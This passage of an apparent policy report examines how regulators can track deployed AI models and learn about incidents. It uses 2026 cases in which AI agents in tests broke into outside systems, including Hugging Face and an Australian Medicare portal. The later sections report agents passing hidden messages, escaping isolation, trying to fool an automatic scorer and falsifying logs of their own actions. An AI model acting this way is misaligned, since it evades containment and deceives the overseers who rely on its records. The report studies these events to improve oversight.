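A developer that runs its own model receives every request but may not keep them for long. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, though in 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered the company to preserve them for several months. Anthropic's 2025 rules let it keep conversations flagged as misuse for up to two years, and the scores its detection software gave them for up to seven. After three years, an investigator might learn that a conversation had been flagged but be unable to read it.

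EU data protection law allows a company to answer an authority's lawful demand. But the company needs a stated purpose for keeping records about identifiable people, and must delete those records when it no longer needs them. Totals that identify nobody are exempt, so a developer can report how many users it has in each country far more easily than it can hand over their conversations.

Privacy promises in contracts with business customers may also block the sharing of logs, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a CAISI report based on three workshops and 87 papers. The report also cites a finding that developers don't know how a model is used further down the chain unless the business deploying it tells them. For example, if a recruitment company sends job applications to a model, the developer may see the text of each application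 but not how many candidates the company rejected as a result.

Developers publish some of what they see of how their models are used. Rao and colleagues point to two studies that report patterns of use without exposing individual users. One describes Clio, an Anthropic system in which a model summarises conversations and groups similar ones. Its published results leave out groups small enough to identify someone. This protects users, but the misuse that most worries an oversight body may be rare enough to be left out too. Clio's designers also warn that their findings may not apply to other companies' models.

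The other study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), used software to classify more than a million conversations without anyone reading them. It found that by mid-2025 over 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. But it covered only consumer accounts, leaving out ChatGPT's business customers and everyone who used OpenAI's models through another company's product, so it can't show how much of the models' total use is for work.

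Misuse reports describe cases that a developer has detected and chosen to publish. OpenAI has issued them since early 2024. In November 2025 Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The company closed the accounts, warned victims and contacted authorities. It could do this because the attackers were using its own service, where their activity left records.

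Such reports don't show how much misuse goes undetected. If a company closes twice as many accounts as the year before, abuse may have doubled or detection may have improved. Stein and colleagues add that a duty to report misuse could encourage companies to look for it less, and that detailed reports could teach attackers what to avoid. An authority could reduce the first problem by asking how many conversations the company checked and how it checked them, as well as how many accounts it closed.

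### Resale through a cloud platform

Many businesses buy access to a model from a cloud platform rather than from its developer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. It copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer can't enter. AWS said in spring 2026 that, as a result, developers can't see Bedrock's logs or what customers send and receive. Securosis, a security research company, says this promise is why regulated companies and European organisations choose Bedrock over buying directly from a developer. The lack of access also prevents developers from looking for misuse.

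Anthropic tried to change this for its most capable models in June 2026. Customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to share their prompts and the model's outputs with Anthropic. The data would be kept for 30 days, and people might review it. Anthropic justified the rule by citing the models' substantially greater capabilities. Securosis objected that customers would need new contracts and legal checks, and that American authorities might obtain the data. It also found that AWS said the data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said it would stay in the customer's AWS environment.

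Anthropic had dropped the requirement by September after complaints from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse without keeping prompts or outputs. If such systems work, developers could still report how much misuse they detect, but investigators would have no conversations to examine afterwards.

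The requirement on Bedrock was only partly dropped. In late November, AWS no longer shared customers' prompts and outputs with Anthropic, but its *Data retention* page still required most customers of Fable 5 and its two successors to let AWS keep this content for up to 30 days and review it. Some customers qualify for an exemption. Who could review these customers' conversations therefore changed twice between April and November, and neither change resulted from a change in AI law.

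Whether a cloud provider retains content also depends on the model. AWS says it doesn't retain content from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. AWS recommends that customers log prompts and outputs themselves, so the business using the model may have the only full record. AWS still has to count tokens for billing, but the counts show only how heavily a company used a model.

Anthropic describes 30 days as the minimum time for keeping the data, after which it deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them. AWS describes 30 days as the maximum. On either account, an authority that first hears of an attack six weeks later can usually get the billing records but not the prompts. The data may also be in another country, because AWS stores them in the region that processed the request, which isn't always the customer's own. An authority therefore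 needs the power to order a platform to keep specific records while the authority prepares a full request.

### Downloaded weights

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that once a developer publishes a model's weights, its usage policy no longer controls what users do, and they can remove the model's safety training in an afternoon. The developer's usage records also stop when the weights are published.

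Other companies may still have records of a model's use. Stein and colleagues point out that cloud platforms host many open models, and a platform that runs one for its customers can count tokens much as it does for a closed model. A business that rents chips and installs the model itself is harder to follow, because the platform may see little more than chip-hours. If someone runs the model on a private machine, outsiders may have no record of it. Officials could therefore learn about a good deal of large-scale commercial use from a few platforms, but not about a small group using its own hardware.

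The download counts that hosts publish are a poor measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face generally counts a download when software requests a particular small file that comes with the model. If a company's automated tests request that file 200 times a day, they add 6,000 downloads in a month, while a copy that serves a million people may add only one. The count also misses copies that people get from other sites or from one another.

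Traffic figures are closer to a measure of use. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies, publishes the number of tokens each model processes. The counts use the same unit for open and closed models, but they cover only OpenRouter's customers, so a model that is popular there could be rarely used in hospitals, or the reverse.

Surveys can reach people who run their own copies of a model. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks businesses whether they use AI. Stein and colleagues think a survey may be enough to estimate the number of users. But an employer can only report what it knows, and participants in the CAISI workshops said staff sometimes use AI through personal accounts.

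Closed models can also give some warning about open ones. In its 2024 *Recommendations*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate would make that runway about four months. If a developer detects a new kind of fraud on its own service, officials may have roughly that long to prepare before people can attempt it with a model that nobody is monitoring.

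### What businesses must tell regulators

Under Article 89 of the EU's AI Act, businesses that build on a model can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the Act. The complaint must identify the provider, describe the facts and explain which rules are at issue. Article 53 entitles these businesses to documentation on the model's abilities and limits, though providers of some open models are exempt.

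A complaint can reveal a problem long after a model's launch. But a company that makes medical software can complain about its model supplier without telling the AI Office how many hospitals use the software, and it may prefer not to complain about a supplier it can't easily replace. Complaints can therefore give the AI Office leads about a model's continued use, but not a regular account of it.

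The Act treats widespread use as a possible sign of systemic risk. When deciding whether to classify a model as posing such a risk, the Commission can presume that it has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This test works for a service with accounts but works poorly for downloaded weights, because their users don't have to register with anyone.

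Another part of the Act requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents, as *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes. These requirements should produce information about continued use, but only in listed fields such as recruitment and education. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register each frontier model before releasing it. The entry would give the model's size, training compute, data, functions, test results and security, and state whether its weights are open. Developers would confirm or update it twice a year. They would also summarise how they monitor use after release, but the proposal doesn't list the number of users or the amount of misuse among the entry's contents, so an official could learn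 that a company watches for fraud without learning how much it found.

Updates would be due every six months, but an open model could catch up with a closed one in four, before the closed model's entry was next due for review. Enforcement may be the most useful part of the proposal for tracking a model's downstream use. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, which would make it harder to sell products based on an unregistered one. Adding usage totals to the twice-yearly update would give officials a basic record of continued use for little extra work.

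### China's filings

China already runs a large filing system for generative AI services that are offered to the public and could influence opinion or mobilise people. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a national filing and 955 applications built on filed models had registered with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures aren't counts of models or companies.

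McKernon and colleagues describe an earlier Chinese register of algorithms, for which providers submit their name, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Filings for generative AI services contain more, typically a safety assessment, details of the training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions used to test the model. Much of this concerns what the model might say, so it would be less useful to an official who wanted to know how well the model could hack. McKernon and colleagues consider the algorithm register a tool mainly for managing AI's effect on public opinion, and ABC Color notes that providers must respect "core socialist values".

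The regulator's totals count launches and apparently don't subtract services that later close, so they don't show how many are still running. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives 1,112 filed services and 731 registered applications at the end of August. Adding the 133 services and 224 applications that the regulator approved in September and October gives exactly the October totals. The estimate that China has over 700 million users of generative AI comes from a report by the country's internet information centre, not from the filings.

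China requires an application to display the name of the filed model it uses and the model's filing or registration number. This preserves a link between product and model that the other routes often lose. If a model turned out to have a serious flaw, officials could use these notices to find many of the products built on it. Elsewhere, they would probably have to ask the developer and every cloud platform for their customer lists. The notices wouldn't reveal a company's private use of the model or copies running abroad.

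China also records some open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed registration for publishing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said its registration with the commerce ministry covered some recent and forthcoming models. Officials learn from registration that a developer plans to publish weights, but not who downloads them. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would also apply to models deployed abroad that contain those technologies.

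### Should hosts keep records and remove models?

Some people want model hosts to keep records of who uploads and downloads powerful open models, and to withdraw a model when an authority notifies them. With such records, a host could warn users about a dangerous flaw, as a carmaker warns owners during a recall, and an investigator could find out who obtained a model before an attack. Hugging Face already lets developers ask for a user's contact details before allowing a download, so basic records are technically feasible, though an email address is weak proof of identity.

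Under the EU's Digital Services Act, hosts must already provide a way to report illegal content and must respond to lawful orders for information, but they have no general duty to monitor what users store. It is less clear when a set of weights counts as illegal content. A model made to generate images of child abuse probably would count, but a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking probably wouldn't, unless some other law prohibited it.

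Critics reply that identity checks would burden students and researchers while missing everyone who already has a copy. In 2024, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights, partly because restrictions would limit what researchers and regulators could learn. It preferred that the government monitor the risks, though it admitted that the government lacked the capacity. It left open requiring platforms to withhold restricted weights later, but warned that an ability may be impossible to remove completely once an open model has it.

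Past cases suggest that copies of a model are hard to retrieve once people have downloaded them. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board, after people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times. The next year Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had shared them publicly through a file-sharing network. Meta knew whom it had approved, but this didn't let it retrieve the copies.

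Keeping records for all 3 million models on Hugging Face would cost a lot, and officials would learn very little from it. A duty to keep records only for the few most capable open models would be easier to defend. It would help hosts warn honest users and give authorities a better idea of early demand, but a determined criminal could use a false name or find another copy. Authorities that want to prevent access altogether have to act before the weights are published.

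There is little public evidence of how hosts respond to authorities. GPT-4chan shows that a host will sometimes act against a model on its own initiative, without an order from a regulator. The clearest recent case is the US government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though both were closed models. Three days after the models appeared on Bedrock, AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke all users' access (InfoQ, 2026). Because the request came from the developer, the case doesn't show how AWS would respond to a direct request from a regulator. AWS could withdraw access because customers had been sending requests to its copies of the models and had none of their own.

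## Whether companies' own reports can be relied on

Misuse reports, usage totals and safety summaries all come from the companies that an authority is meant to check, and usually nobody else has a record to compare them with. In 2026, however, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) entered other organisations' systems during tests, and in two of these cases documents from both sides show who knew what, and when.

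| Event | Company found out | Authority or victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link made on 20 July; early signs from May | Hugging Face on 20 July; European Commission before the public | 16 July by Hugging Face, which didn't know whose model it was; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 23 September, by the prime minister |
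| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | By 30 July | European Commission before the public | 30 July |
| Google's model at three companies, May | By 18 September | – | 18 September |

OpenAI's technical report supplies most of the first row. The Medicare dates come mainly from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out day by day. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives Anthropic's dates, and Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) gives Google's. The dash means these accounts give no date. The Medicare breach happened early on 19 June Australian time, so the government heard of it 83 days later, or 84 counting from the American date.

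None of these accounts describes an AI oversight body discovering an incident. The delays have three causes, and each needs a different remedy. A company may not know what its agents have done, it may know but have no duty to tell anyone, or it may report late or leave things out.

### When the company doesn't know

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had told law enforcement and didn't know which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data.

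OpenAI linked itself to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own network. It found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says his favourite detail is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by trying to warn the victim.

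Some of OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced a security alert to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled another alert on 5 July didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report more critically, saying it shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

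A reporting deadline normally starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a law must specify whose awareness counts. If a five-day deadline had started when the on-call staff became aware of trouble on 27 June, a notice would have been due on 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face's systems began. But the staff had seen trouble only inside OpenAI's own research network, which most incident laws don't cover. To require a notice at that stage, the law would also have to cover near misses, as Kolt and colleagues proposed.

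The Medicare case shows that a deadline alone can do little. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for 54 of the 83 days. With a five-day deadline, the government would have heard by 17 August, 59 days after the event. To shorten those 54 days, a law would have to make developers monitor their internal tests, keep the logs and search old runs for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

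### When no law requires a report

In July, the EU's AI Act already required providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but until 2 August the Commission couldn't fine those that didn't. Officials called OpenAI's and Anthropic's briefings voluntary. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied, OpenAI met it. Counting from 20 July, it had until the 25th, and it had told the Commission and the public by the 21st.

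Whether the Act required OpenAI to report the attack depends on which model was responsible. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, and a more capable, unreleased research model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. If the Act doesn't cover pure research models, OpenAI may have had a duty to report only Sol's share.

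OpenAI also changed its description of the research model. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model". A week later the company added that it was an internal prototype and "was never intended for public release". This may have been just a clarification, but an official who relied on the first statement could have misjudged whether the Commission had jurisdiction.

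American law probably didn't require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare breach. California's SB 53 was in force, but neither event clearly met its narrow definition of an incident. New York's law doesn't take effect until January. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

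Australia had no reporting law for AI incidents. Its data-breach rules protect personal information, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached any. An auditor had recommended that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, get timely notice when other organisations lose data containing Medicare numbers. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, that change might need new legislation. Such notice wouldn't have helped here, because the portal held only statistics.

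The Australian government has since accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the case. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. The government has therefore agreed only to consider making such reports mandatory.

Google has also signed the Code, but its case is harder to classify because Mynavi News doesn't say when the company discovered that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Either Google's monitoring failed and it found out only in September, or it knew in May and kept quiet for four months. In the second case, the Commission could have fined it only for the silence after 2 August.

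In the clearest example of a company knowing about an incident it had no evident duty to report, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. Satter wrote for Reuters that OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters had reported it, and didn't immediately explain why it had waited. OpenAI said in its statement that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

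Using a wiki without permission isn't hacking and does little damage, so a law that requires companies to report only harmful incidents would not cover it. But agents had also passed messages without permission in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A useful reporting duty would therefore cover any case in which agents get around a control meant to contain them, whether or not it causes harm. OpenAI said in September that it would publish its own framework for reporting these cases. Johnston objects that a company can decide not to follow a voluntary framework.

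### When the report is late or incomplete

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, Australian time, and the company told the government 29 days later. In between, on 1 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and didn't mention the breach, according to Mynavi News, though Altman may not have known about it.

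OpenAI's notice was easy to overlook. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address meant for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

The government caused some of that delay. Services Australia has also been slow to report its own data breaches, taking 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 out of 165, according to iTnews. A deadline for companies would work better if they had a named office to write to and a standard form, and if that office had to alert the AI oversight body within a set time.

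OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This is a fair reason for some delay, because a search through billions of runs will produce false alarms, and wrongly telling a government that it has been hacked wastes its time, but it doesn't explain 29 days of silence very well. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published preliminary findings the day after it made the link. Hugging Face had already gone public by then, whereas nobody in the Australian government knew about the incident there. Two cases can't show that this is why OpenAI disclosed faster, but they suggest that an authority shouldn't expect the same speed when only the company knows.

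OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack, published on 21 July, was quick but left a lot out. It said that the company's security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't mention what staff had seen in May or the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI described the May message boards at a security conference on 5 August, and its technical report of 26 August included the June decision. An authority that closed its file in July would have concluded that OpenAI had had no warning. The remedy is to require a short first notice followed by updates, and to penalise companies that fail to correct statements they know are wrong. The Commission's formal requests in late August gave it a way to demand such corrections.

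### What OpenAI and others volunteered

Companies also disclosed things that outsiders might never have found. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that Services Australia's systems had missed the breach. Without OpenAI's email, the government might still not know about it. OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

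In September OpenAI disclosed six other instances of misaligned behaviour, ITPro reports. It has also published an account of incidents during tests run by outside organisations, including one in which a badly configured test environment gave models access to the internet. Its technical report on Hugging Face contains the most damaging facts in the case, including the June decision, and a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would have left those out.

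These disclosures show that OpenAI is willing to publish some bad news, but they don't show how much remains unpublished. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relays a Reuters report that six groups of outside investigators had found more than 10 undisclosed websites where OpenAI's agents exchanged messages during a test. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log every such case and have independent researchers investigate the most serious.

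Incidents found by outsiders can help estimate how many are missing from a company's report. Suppose a company reports 20 incidents, and outsiders searching separately find 10, of which 5 are on the company's list. Since the list includes half of the incidents the outsiders found, it probably includes about half of all incidents, which puts the true total near 40. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low if both searches favour the same conspicuous incidents. The method also requires outsiders to count incidents that are already known, and the published figure of 10 websites covers only new ones.

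### What METR could and couldn't check

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

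OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but they couldn't search the company's systems directly or run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied a much broader set, which led to substantial revisions of the report.

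METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but according to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious experiments, and no sign that agents had managed to alter logs afterwards, though it couldn't rule this out. An honest company could therefore give an authority false records without knowing it, in any report that relies on logs.

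METR couldn't assess whether OpenAI had handled the incident well, how effective its safeguards were, the full extent of the breach, or whether it was part of a broader pattern, because the agreed terms excluded those questions. The agreed period began on 26 June, but almost everything METR read dated from 7 July or later. Although the decision of 27 June fell within that period, the questions METR could examine didn't cover it. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't check its claims. The evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and when they knew it, therefore comes mostly from the company itself. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers.

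OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. It admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

The team had so much material that it had to rely on AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR said it couldn't rule out that Sol had misled it. The next investigation may be even harder, because the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer Astra model revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in the company's tests, according to Fortune.

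A public investigator with legal powers could choose its own questions. The US National Transportation Safety Board can enter the site of a plane crash and subpoena records, and the airline doesn't choose which dates the board examines. Giving an AI investigator similar powers would solve the problems of limited scope and redaction, but not the shortage of people able to read a thousand very long transcripts. Evaluators already inside a company could at least start work before the logs disappeared.

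### Reports from victims and employees

Victims can report an incident before the company responsible knows about it, as Hugging Face did. But they may not know who attacked them, or may not notice the attack at all, as happened at Services Australia. Hugging Face had found the address of an OpenAI server in its records, and OpenAI had Hugging Face's credentials in its files, but each needed the other's evidence to be sure. An oversight body that received technical details from victims and passed them confidentially to the few leading developers might have connected this evidence before 20 July.

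Employees could have raised the alarm earlier, since some had seen the agents' messages by late May. OpenAI credits security alerts and its later reviews, not staff complaints, with uncovering the two incidents. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who saw odd messages in May would have struggled to show a danger to more than 50 lives or $1 billion of property, so SB 53's protection might not have applied.

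In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August, and the Commission's confidential channel accepts such reports. But a research model may fall outside the Act, so there might be no breach to report. The directive also takes effect through member states' national laws, which offer limited help to an engineer in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer. Protection would be more useful if it covered honest reports of any event on a published list, including agents escaping a test environment, so that employees didn't first have to judge whether the law had been broken.

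### Cloud and chip records

Records of computing power can expose a false figure for a training run, but they would have revealed very little about these attacks. If each of the 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second using a model with 100 billion active parameters, together they would have needed about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, the output of 30 of the chips in the earlier examples. Including the text they read might raise that to 300 chips, or 0.3 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster, which is too little to notice on the electricity meter or the cloud bill.

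Such records are better for checking what a company says it did afterwards. OpenAI reports that it stopped all training and inference related to the research model on 25 July. A platform that rented OpenAI the chips could confirm that a large job had ended on that date, but not which model the job involved or whether the work had resumed elsewhere.

Network records could reveal more. A data centre or cloud platform that logs outgoing connections could match them by time and address with a victim's logs, without reading what the agents wrote. It would have to keep its logs long enough, though. If a platform had kept them for 90 days, those from the Medicare breach would have expired two days before Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach.
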